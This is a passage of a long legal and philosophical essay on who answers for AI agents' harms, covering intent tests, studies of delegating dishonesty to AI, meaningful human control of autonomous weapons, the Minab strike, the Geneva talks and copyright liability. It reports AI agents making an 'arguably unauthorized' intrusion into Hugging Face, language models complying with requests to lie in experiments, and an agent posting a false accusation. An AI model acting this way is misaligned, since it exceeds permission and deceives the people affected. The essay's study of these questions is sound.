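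Goal persistence is whether a system keeps pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles, as people do when they act on purpose. In another experiment, an agent had to build a small web server while the researchers' setup repeatedly broke things. In 50 trials it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. This is good evidence that the agent acted with purpose, but only towards that goal. An agent may persist in trying to finish a test without recognising that a shortcut is illegal. The result may also not generalise, since one agent in the Hugging Face incident noted that the group had "diverged" from its original task.

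Under inducement of reliance, the question is whether someone designed the system to win people's trust. If an AI debt-collection agent poses as a sympathetic adviser, this can be useful evidence that its designer wanted tenants to believe it. But most products are designed to seem trustworthy, and wanting users to believe true statements does not by itself show an intent to deceive them.

Opacity is the factor easiest to challenge. Gervais and Nay argue that when nobody can reconstruct why a system acted, requiring proof of a specific human intent would let everyone escape responsibility. That may justify relaxing the rules of proof against a company that controls the system, but opacity is not evidence of intent, because not knowing why something happened gives no reason to think anybody meant it.

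Deployment context would lower the threshold in areas such as finance and healthcare, or where a system deals with children. Operators there should certainly take more care, but a critic could say that this justifies a stricter duty of care, and that calling the result "intent" only makes the defendant seem more blameworthy.

None of the five factors directly tests whether the system registered that a statement was false or that it lacked permission, which matters most in fraud and hacking law. The best evidence of this in the Hugging Face case is the agent's note that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Such notes may not show what drove the behaviour, but they are closer to the legal question than persistence is. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) includes foresight in its own behavioural test, which is a step towards testing for this kind of knowledge.

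Gervais and Nay are more cautious about criminal liability than about compensation. They reject the idea that a machine can be guilty, and would ask whether the people who deployed it consciously took an unjustifiable risk. They think that experiments like theirs make it harder to plead ignorance, and that a company which deliberately avoids testing a system may count as knowing what the tests would have shown. They also suggest narrow new offences for dangerous deployment that would not require intent to cause harm. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises a similar possibility for Britain, whose hacking statute dates from 1990. Such offences seem better than interpreting "intentionally" more broadly. They would hold a company responsible for running a reckless test, and the bills before Congress already go some way in this direction.

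### Vague goals and deniable cheating

So far the operators have been innocent of the wrong itself, but some people may give a vague instruction because they hope the machine will do something they would rather not ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants.

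In the main task, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by writing explicit rules (such as what to report when the die showed a two), choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

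About 95% of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they wrote rules. When they only had to set a goal, 12% to 16% were honest. Those who chose examples fell between the people who wrote rules and those who set a goal. When people could choose not to delegate, they also cheated more with the vague methods.

Other studies in the series had people write instructions in ordinary language to human helpers or to language models. People did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the models complied much more often. When told to cheat fully in the die task, human helpers complied 42% of the time and the models 93%. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

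The stakes were small and the models are now old, so the compliance rates are weak evidence of how current AI agents behave. The finding about people is likely to hold for longer. Some participants may have taken the profit setting as permission from the researchers, who had put it there. But commercial software also comes with settings that someone else chose, and its users may reason the same way.

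A vague instruction was fairly good evidence of intent in this experiment. The dice had already been rolled, so the machine could increase the profit only by lying, and a participant who understood the task and chose maximum profit was in effect asking it to lie. Most real goals can be achieved honestly. A landlord can get late rent paid through reminders, a payment plan or a court claim, so the five-word instruction does not show that the landlord wanted anything dishonest.

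Courts could ask whether the person knew of an honest way for the agent to achieve the goal. If a sales manager tells an agent to get a competitor's confidential price list by tonight, knowing that nobody will hand it over, the manager has in effect asked for a theft. A manager who removes a rule against deception, or tells the agent not to report how it got the list, has made an effort not to know. American courts can treat this as knowledge, under the name of wilful blindness, if the manager believed that wrongdoing was highly probable. Failing to read the agent's log would not be enough on its own.

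Given these experiments, developers also bear some responsibility for how easy it is to cheat without saying so. In the die task, most people who had to write out the lie chose not to lie. An agent would put the sales manager in a similar position if it replied, "The only way I can find to get this list is to use someone else's password. Should I?" Some managers would say no, and a prosecutor could much more easily prove the intent of those who said yes.

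## Meaningful human control: the test proposed for autonomous weapons

Courts that look for a guilty mind behind an AI agent's act may find that nobody had one. Many governments and campaigners want to prevent this with autonomous weapons by banning any weapon that people do not control well enough to be held responsible for what it does. This requirement is usually called meaningful human control. War has its own law and much higher stakes than other uses of AI agents, but the problem is similar, because a person sets a goal and some limits and a machine picks the particular act.

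Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. The US Department of Defense uses the term for weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. This covers some weapons that armies have had for years, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, and its Harpy drone, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar to attack.

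### Control or judgment

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group is named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. It wanted international law to require meaningful human control over individual attacks, so a general could not just approve a weapon and leave the rest to the software.

Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff later explained what the word "meaningful" adds. Most people would not accept a machine that used force with no human control, or a person who pressed the fire button whenever a prompt appeared on a screen, without understanding the situation. Roff and Moyes thought that meaningful control requires predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, time to intervene, and someone who will have to answer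 for the result.

The slightly older American standard comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government defended this wording in a 2018 paper for the international talks in Geneva. It argued that an operator might control every function of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgment if they reflexively approve each strike the weapon recommends. It also argued that a commander who studies an area and decides when and where to release a weapon may exercise a good deal of judgment without choosing the final target.

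This is a good point, and Roff and Moyes would accept much of it. The disagreement is mainly about timing. Article 36 wants a person to apply their mind to each attack, while careful decisions about design and deployment may be enough under the directive.

The directive is a policy, so the government can change it without asking Congress. The Department of Defense revised it in January 2023 and kept the phrase about human judgment. Another revision is under way. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Tan (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, that a memorandum Trump signed that month gave officials 90 days to update the directive, and that they had published no new version by late September. Congress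 may also intervene, since a Senate panel has approved its own rules on autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

### Sparrow's argument that nobody could be blamed

In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that no person could justly be blamed for the crimes of a sufficiently autonomous weapon. He imagined an aircraft, flown by an AI system, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have shown they want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and might have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot did this, a court could convict the pilot of a war crime.

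Sparrow asked who could be held responsible in place of a pilot. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, and they could not have foreseen every choice made by a machine built to choose for itself. He thought that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The officer who sent the aircraft out is a more promising candidate, because officers already answer for the risks of weapons such as artillery. But Sparrow thought that blaming the officer becomes less fair the more the weapon's own choices determine who dies. He saw no point in blaming the machine, because something that cannot suffer cannot be punished. He compared it to a child soldier, who is too independent for an adult to control fully but not mature enough to bear the blame.

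Matthias had described a similar responsibility gap three years earlier, but thought it unrealistic for society to give up learning machines. Sparrow thought armies had to give up weapons like this one, because an army can fight justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths it causes. Otherwise, he argued, it fails to respect the people it kills.

The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a conscientious officer would use such a weapon only where it can recognise the people it may lawfully attack. An officer who sends it anywhere else is to blame for what follows. This is a good account of blame for bad deployments, but it does not settle who is responsible when a careful officer's aircraft still bombs the surrendering soldiers.

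Another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, argues that an officer can control an outcome without controlling the machine. On his account, an officer controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. Suppose an officer knows that an aircraft, if sent, will destroy any tank on a certain bridge. The officer then controls whether tanks on the bridge survive, even without controlling the aircraft's route. However, the officer has to know that the situation is similar to those in which the aircraft behaves predictably. The situation can change after launch, since the crew of a mobile radar can drive it from an empty field to the grounds of a hospital while a Harpy is still circling.

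Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think it matters more morally whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly than whether someone can be blamed for the harm it does, and they want governments to regulate its design accordingly. If a bridge collapses although its engineers met a sensible safety standard, there may be nobody to blame, but it was still right to build the bridge. Their argument seems right about accidents. But an army that knowingly tolerated a certain rate of attacks on surrendering soldiers would look more like an accomplice than an unlucky engineer, so even under their proposal there may be someone to blame for those attacks.

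A state could also agree to pay for all the harm its weapons did to civilians, whether or not anyone was at fault. The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini object that compensation cannot replace criminal punishment because a payment, unlike a trial, does not publicly condemn what an individual did.

Sparrow's argument still applies after these replies, but only when engineers tested a weapon well and an officer used it sensibly, yet the weapon did something that would have been a crime if a person had done it. Nobody knows how often that would happen. An army that saw it happen repeatedly could no longer call it unforeseeable, so the argument should be strongest for the earliest cases.

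### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. For example, if a commander would call off an attack because a bus full of civilians had arrived, the weapon should hold its fire too. The tracing condition requires that the system's acts can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold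 them responsible for its effects.

A landmine can meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. Suppose a trained soldier buries one under a path, knowing how it works and that people will rightly blame him if it kills a child. The explosion can be traced to him. But the mine fails tracking because it will go off under anyone heavy enough, not only the enemy troops he meant to stop.

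A system can also pass tracking and fail tracing. Suppose a warship's defence system reliably tells missiles from airliners and holds its fire when the captain would want it to. But the captain took command last week, nobody has trained the crew, and the manufacturer's engineers believed the navy would use the system only for target practice. The system responds to the right reasons, but if it shoots down an airliner, there may be no one who understood both what it could do and that they would have to answer for what it did.

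Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system or approve each act. A system that runs unattended can meet both, and an officer who approves every strike without understanding the weapon may not satisfy tracing. The account is therefore easy to apply outside war. The landlord's AI agent failed tracking when it posted a false accusation, since the landlord presumably wanted the rent without defaming anybody. It probably passed tracing, because most people who have used a chatbot know it can make things up and could work out that one with a public account might do so in public.

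A system's failure to meet one of the conditions does not excuse anyone. The soldier who laid the mine is to blame if it kills a child, even though the mine is not under meaningful human control in this sense. So the account is better suited to deciding whether to release a system than to assigning blame afterwards. Someone who releases a system knowing that it does not track the right reasons is at fault for releasing it.

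It is also unclear whose reasons a system should track when people disagree. A developer may want a shopping agent to favour certain retailers, while the shopper wants the lowest price. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to the relevant moral reasons, but somebody still has to decide which reasons are relevant.

### Varying the control with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the amount of human control should depend on the weapon and where an army uses it. They think a human must be able to catch mistakes before the weapon kills civilians, a court must be able to convict someone if the attack is a crime, and a human must make the decision to take a life.

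They argue that no single formula ensures meaningful human control for every weapon. The Dutch government has suggested that commanders can exercise enough control while planning an attack, but this does not help when a circling drone comes across a bus that was not in the plan. A ban on all autonomy would go too far, because it would outlaw systems like Iron Dome, which hardly anyone objects to.

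Amoroso and Tamburrini use five levels of control, slightly changed from a list by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps to carry out the attack | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack | By default |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack | For targets that people chose during planning, or where there are no civilians, such as the high seas |
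| 4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises and can call off the attack | For defences against objects such as missiles and shells |
| 5 | Selects and attacks targets | Sets the goal at the start | Almost never |

A weapon would need level 1 or 2 unless states had agreed on an exception. The exceptions would depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. The ability to learn, act in a swarm or circle for hours would be a reason to require more control, because it makes the weapon harder to predict.

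The levels can be hard to apply. Suppose a soldier fires several missiles at a line of enemy tanks, and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves so that no two hit the same one. Strictly speaking, each missile picks its own target, which sounds like level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini count it as level 1 because a person chose the whole line of tanks. This is sensible, but it shows that the level depends on how narrowly a person has to define the target, much as foreseeability in negligence depends on how broadly a court describes the harm.

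Levels 3 and 4 also rely on people to notice the machine's mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's decisions too much, and say it gets worse when a person's only role is to override decisions already made. Many weapons may also act too fast for anyone to override them. Requiring approval beforehand is better, but most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command when prompted.

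The general approach would suit civilian AI agents. A landlord could let an agent send routine reminders unattended, insist on approving any discount, and write all public posts personally. Control would then be greatest where a mistake would do the most damage or be hardest to undo, and the landlord would have few enough approval requests to read them properly.

### Commanders, states and armed groups

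International law already has rules for people who have only partial control over those who do the harm. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict military commanders because of crimes they did not order. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, allows a conviction only if the commander had effective command and control of the troops, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

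Effective control here means the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes, so high rank alone is not enough. In 2018, the court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had given too little weight to how little he could do from another country.

The operator of an AI agent often has more practical power than Bemba did, since they can switch the agent off. But command responsibility applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by making it an offence for a commander to keep using a weapon that they should know is attacking civilians. Such an offence would cover later attacks much better than the first, because the commander may have had no warning of the first.

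A separate body of law decides when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. In the 1980s, the United States armed, trained and paid the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that this support did not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. Even a decisive part in organising the group and selecting its targets would not have been enough, because the United States needed to have effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. It was still responsible for its own actions, including mining Nicaraguan harbours and giving the contras a manual that encouraged abuses.

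The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in *Tadić* (1999). To decide whether Bosnian Serb forces had been acting for the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, it asked whether that state had overall control of them. A state had overall control of an organised armed group if it helped plan the group's general military activity as well as funding or equipping it. The state did not need to have given instructions for any particular act.

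In 2007, the International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It said the test stretched the connection between a state and the act "almost to breaking point". The court found that the massacre at Srebrenica was not Serbia's act, but that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide. Similarly, a court could find that the landlord did not make the accusation but was careless in letting it happen.

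Effective control resembles the American copyright test, because both require control over the particular result. Overall control is closer to an employer's right to control. The landlord equipped the AI agent and set its goal but did not direct the false post, so the post would be the landlord's act only under the overall control test from *Tadić*.

However, the comparison is imperfect because both tests are for groups of people with their own aims, who might have fought without the state's help. AI agents are more like a state's own army. States are responsible for what their soldiers do on duty, even when the soldiers disobey orders, and the International Court of Justice would treat a group that depended completely on a state in the same way. An AI agent depends on its operator and developer far more than the contras depended on the United States. A state therefore cannot deny responsibility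 for an air strike just because its drone chose the target. The gap that troubled Sparrow concerns individuals, since there may be no person to convict even when it is obvious which state is responsible.

### Whether control is the right thing to ask for

One complaint about meaningful human control is that it is too vague to be a rule. Diplomats have found the vagueness useful, because governments that want different things can all support the phrase. But a soldier or judge has to know whether a ten-second check counts, and cannot tell from the phrase. The American standard is no clearer, since "appropriate" could cover almost anything.

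Other critics doubt that control should be the aim. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger. If he is right, insisting on human control could lead to more civilian deaths. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that even a machine with a better average record may make disastrous mistakes that a person would easily avoid. For example, researchers tricked image-recognition software into labelling a toy turtle as a rifle. This is a fair reason to keep a person involved for now, but people make disastrous mistakes too, and the reason gets weaker as machines improve.

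The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argued in 2023 that people want human control for different purposes, including safety, accountability and human dignity, and that each purpose calls for different arrangements. This helps explain why the debate keeps returning to the same arguments. A second automated check may be better than a tired officer at preventing an attack on the wrong building. But for an officer to be fairly held accountable for an attack, they need the information and authority to refuse it, even if they seldom catch an error. An army that put an officer there only to have someone to blame would be creating a moral crumple zone.

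In 2026 Davidovic argued that AI agents built on language models displace human judgment earlier in the chain of decisions. Most of the debate has been about the last step, when a person or a machine selects a target and fires. Suppose an agent reads thousands of intercepted messages, decides which ones matter, and writes a two-page summary for an officer, who spends an hour on it and then chooses a target. Because the officer made the final decision without time pressure, this would count as level 1 or 2 in Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, the levels with the most human control. But if the agent left out a message saying that a family had moved into the target building, the officer could not have taken that into account.

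Tracking handles this problem better because it applies to the whole system of people and machines, including the part that gathers the facts. The same problem arises in civilian life when a landlord approves a harsh letter because an AI agent reports that the tenant ignored four reminders. The landlord has exercised judgment, but on facts that the agent supplied and may have got wrong.

### The strike on a school in Minab

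A real case of this kind may have occurred in the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

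AI's role in the strike is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

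These facts do not show that a machine chose the school. Outdated intelligence can also mislead people working without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government said that planners had relied on old maps and faulty databases. The difference in 2026 may have been speed. A thousand strikes in a day averages one about every 86 seconds. Many teams were presumably working at once, so we can't tell from this average how long anyone spent on the school, but a faster pace leaves less time to check whether the records on a building are still accurate.

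If a person did approve the strike, that would satisfy a rule that a human must make the final decision, but not Roff and Moyes's standard, which also requires accurate information. If the press reports are right, responsibility would also fall on those who kept the target records, those who set the pace and those who ignored the warnings. Minab would then be a case in which many people share responsibility, rather than one in which nobody is responsible. To confirm this, an investigation would have to establish who knew what, which is a good reason to require armies to record what their AI systems showed people and when.

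### The talks in Geneva

Governments have spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In 2019 they endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use autonomous weapons. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how, in 2023, the members asked a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the group and produced a series of drafts, which more than 70 states now support as a basis for negotiations.

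The experts finished in early September 2026. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced late changes to the text, including the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Xinhua's Tan adds that the two countries also cut a requirement for the systems to work predictably and reliably, and that the Pentagon's 2023 directive has provisions similar to some of those removed. The US government may have preferred not to turn its own policy into an international commitment, but it was already revising that policy. Human Rights Watch concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not reflect all the experts' progress but was good enough to start negotiating from.

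The treaty's members met in November to decide whether to do so. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed and very critical account of the meeting. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, someone proposed a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed to know what that meant. At around two on Saturday morning, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words too, and they were removed by half past three.

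The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its contents and legal force open. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that they had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) treats the outcome as more of an advance, because experts now have two years to write a text.

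Moving from discussing rules to drafting them is some progress. But the members who objected to the word "negotiate" can also veto the finished text, so this process seems unlikely to produce a strong requirement of human control. Løvold thinks states that are serious about the problem should work outside the process. Governments did this in 1997, when they agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines in a separate treaty that the United States and Russia never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could define meaningful human control more precisely, because its supporters would not need everyone's consent, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out.

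## Credit and blame: whether the copyright test can assign responsibility

The American test of human authorship decides who deserves a right, whereas lawyers and diplomats worked out the rules on employers, carelessness and weapons to decide who must answer for harm. Someone might still apply the authorship test to harm, because the Copyright Office has studied short instructions to generative AI more closely than most courts have. They could argue that a person who did not determine what a machine produced should neither own the result nor answer for the damage it does.

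### The case for a single test

Using a single test for credit and blame would stop people from claiming credit for a work while denying blame for it. An artist might say "I made this" when an AI picture wins a prize, but "the machine made this" when the picture turns out to copy somebody's photograph. The artist had the same control over the picture in both cases, because the prompts were the same.

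A demanding test would also protect people from blame for things they did not choose. Matthias's argument about the responsibility gap started from the premise that responsibility requires control. Authorship requires a great deal of control. The test can also divide one output between a person and a machine, as the Copyright Office did when it registered only the hand-drawn parts of *Rose Enigma*. A court could similarly hold the landlord responsible only for the sentences of an email that the landlord dictated.

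The law scholar Michael Goodyear makes a narrower version of this argument in *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* (Issues in Science and Technology). He points out that the Copyright Office refuses to register AI output because neither the developer nor the user controls the expression enough. That same expression makes an output infringe someone else's copyright. If a student has too little control over a chatbot's song lyrics to own them, it seems harsh to treat him as having copied them from Taylor Swift.

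### What the test would reward

Suppose one landlord gives an AI agent two pages of instructions, with sample letters, a list of facts it may mention and a ban on writing to anyone but the tenant. Another landlord just types "get the late rent paid". Under the authorship test, the first landlord has the better claim to be the author of what the agent writes, and so would bear more responsibility if a letter did harm, while the second would bear almost none.

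The copyright test harmlessly encourages people who want copyright to contribute more, but using it to assign blame would give people who want to avoid blame a reason to contribute less. In the experiments with die rolls, people cheated much more when they only had to set a goal than when they had to write out rules. A law that excused vague instructions would encourage this kind of cheating.

The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. Anyone may use a picture that has no author, but when nobody is responsible for a harm, the victim goes uncompensated. Copyright law can therefore reasonably require the applicant to prove authorship, which is why Jason Allen's secrecy about his prompts weakens his case. But if the tenant had to prove that the landlord authored the false post, the landlord would hold the best evidence and would gain by withholding it.

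I think the most serious problem is that the copyright test requires control over expression and gives no credit for ideas, when the idea is often what makes an act wrongful. If the landlord tells the agent to "let people know my tenant is a thief" and the agent chooses the rest of the wording, the landlord is not the post's author. But the damage comes from the post's meaning, which the landlord chose. Likewise, someone who tells an agent to break into a competitor's server has supplied only an idea, however much skill the agent puts into the break-in. Courts could not fix this by requiring less control, because even a very lenient authorship test would still ignore the idea.

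### Sufficient without being necessary

A defender of the test could reply that authorship-level control is sufficient for responsibility but not necessary. Anyone who dictates a false accusation word for word would be responsible for it, while people with less control could still be responsible on other grounds, such as authority or carelessness. This answers the objection about vague instructions, because they would no longer excuse anyone, and it leaves victims with other people to sue.

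However, the reply works only if the person controlled the act as well as the text. Suppose the landlord dictates to the AI agent a blunt private letter about the tenant, addressed to a solicitor, and the agent posts it on the message board. The landlord wrote every word, but the harm to the tenant comes from publication, which the landlord did not choose.

Even complete control over the act does not establish fault. The agent might report, convincingly but wrongly, that the tenant has three court judgments for unpaid rent, leading the landlord to dictate the accusation and choose the message board. The post is plainly the landlord's act. But the tenant would usually still have to show that the landlord was negligent, and the landlord may have had good reason to believe the report.

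With these limits the reply seems correct, but it settles only cases that were already easy. When a person specified all the details, it is clear whose act it was without a special test, but people use AI agents to avoid having to specify all the details.

### How copyright decides who made a copy

Copyright law itself does not use the authorship test to assign blame. A person who photocopies a novel adds no expression and gets no copyright in the photocopy, but may well be liable for making it. People can also be liable for copying without knowing that they are doing it. In 1976, a court held George Harrison liable for "My Sweet Lord" because he had subconsciously copied an earlier hit.

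When a machine makes a copy, courts ask whose volitional conduct caused it. The rule comes from *Netcom* (1995), in which an internet provider's computers automatically reproduced a copyrighted work that a customer had posted online. Copyright infringement does not require fault, but the court held that direct liability still required "some element of volition or causation", which was missing when someone else used the provider's system to make the copy.

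The leading application of the rule is the Second Circuit's *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc.* (2008). The cable company Cablevision planned to let subscribers record television programmes on its own servers instead of on a box at home. Television and film companies sued, arguing that Cablevision would be making the copies. The court called this a dispute over the "authorship of the infringing conduct", but did not ask who had determined any expression. It identified two possible causes of a copy, Cablevision's design and maintenance of the system and a customer's order to record a particular programme.

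The Second Circuit held that the customer made the copies. It reasoned that "the person who actually presses the button" on a home video recorder makes the copy, whoever built or owns the machine. The lower court had compared Cablevision to a copy shop that reproduces readings for professors, which would be directly liable. The appeals judges thought this overlooked an important difference, since a shop employee decides to operate the copier after receiving a request, whereas a recording system carries out commands automatically. Cablevision chose which channels were available, but it did not control which programmes they showed or when.

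The customers were not necessarily liable, since the Supreme Court had decided in 1984 that recording broadcast television to watch later is generally lawful. But the case shows how little control the rule requires. A person who presses "record" counts as having copied the programme, even though pressing it would never make them its author.

The rule works well when pressing the button determines what the machine will copy. A Cablevision customer picks a specific programme, but the landlord's five words don't specify a message, a recipient or a website. An AI agent follows commands like the recorder, but it also makes choices like those of the copy shop's employee. If a court emphasises that the agent follows commands, the operator pressed the button and is responsible for everything that followed. A court that emphasises the agent's choices might instead see the company that runs the system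 as similar to the copy shop, although no employee of the company decided anything.

The search company Perplexity has relied on the first comparison. Spencer West's *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* describes suits alleging that Perplexity's AI takes journalism from behind paywalls and repeats it to paying customers, sometimes word for word. Perplexity replied that its users, not the company, make any copies. According to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*, it has also argued that it cannot be liable for automated answers to users' prompts. The argument looks weaker for Perplexity than it was for Cablevision, because someone who asks what happened in an election has not chosen an article to copy and may not know which articles the answer draws on.

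### Goodyear's fictitious infringer

Goodyear thinks that in most cases neither the user nor the developer causes an AI system to infringe. He imagines Shane, who asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for a love song for his boyfriend, sets the lyrics to music and posts a recording on YouTube. The lyrics resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story", but Shane asked only for a generic love song, and Anthropic presumably tried to prevent copying.

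In Goodyear's view, the AI system determined the expression, so courts should treat it as the direct infringer and as a fictitious legal person, a status he compares to the legal personality of companies. People would be liable only for what they contributed to the system's infringement. A user or developer who encouraged the system to infringe would be liable. A developer would also be liable if it learned of a specific problem, such as Shane's lyrics, and did not take steps to prevent similar copying. Goodyear calls this a "notice-and-revision" test. He argues that automatic liability would discourage new companies and might not prevent much copying, because developers cannot precisely control their models.

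His proposal avoids blaming Shane for a resemblance he could not have expected. But Shane's case may not need a fictitious infringer, because he also sang the song and put it online. Those are his own acts whoever wrote the lyrics, and copyright law does not excuse them merely because he was unaware of the resemblance. The fiction would matter more if an AI agent had both written and posted the song, since there would then be no later human act to rely on.

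A fictitious person with no money cannot pay damages, so the victim depends entirely on claims against people. Under notice-and-revision, the developer does not have to pay for a first infringement that it had no warning of and did not encourage. This may be tolerable when a song resembles one of Taylor Swift's, because the developer can prevent the next infringement and her losses are probably small. It would be a poor rule for a false accusation that keeps a tenant from getting their next home. Goodyear suggests that his approach could influence AI liability more broadly, but it fits harms that build up through repetition much better than harms that happen once.

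Treating the system as a legal person also creates a tension. Goodyear mentions that employers are responsible for what employees do at work, but he rejects a similar rule for AI because it would make people liable automatically. If the system is a person by legal fiction, there needs to be a reason not to extend the fiction and treat it as an employee. The Ninth Circuit avoided this problem in Amazon's case against Perplexity by treating the AI agent as a tool and looking for a person who had used it.

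A Supreme Court decision has since made notice-and-revision harder for American courts to adopt. Music companies had told Cox, an internet provider, which subscribers were sharing songs illegally, and sued it for continuing to serve them. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* reports that on March 25, 2026, the Court found Cox not liable because it had neither induced the infringement nor provided a service tailored to it. *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), from AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, explains that the majority limited contributory liability to parties who intended their service to be used for infringement. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept a test based on material contribution. Goodyear's test makes a developer liable for knowing about a problem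 and failing to fix it, so Congress would probably have to enact it.

*Cox* also weakens part of the reasoning in *Cartoon Network*. The Second Circuit accepted a narrow rule on direct liability partly because contributory liability remained available against companies like Cablevision. After *Cox*, a company that neither makes the copy nor intends anyone to make it may escape both kinds of liability.

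Midjourney has already argued that *Cox* defeats the film studios' contributory claim because there is no evidence that it encouraged users to make infringing pictures, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (July 2026). Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios replied that Midjourney was misreading the decision, which still allows claims for intentionally promoting infringement. Both sides can describe *Cox* accurately and still disagree about whether Midjourney intentionally promoted infringement.

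### Two ways to measure a person's part

The difference between credit and blame is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a landlord's AI agent can take eight actions, and the landlord can give it four instructions:

| Instruction | Actions it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Remind the tenant | Send an email, or send a letter |
| Offer a deal | Offer a discount, or offer a payment plan |
| Take legal action | File a small claim, or serve an eviction notice |
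| Warn other landlords | Post an accurate warning, or post a false accusation |

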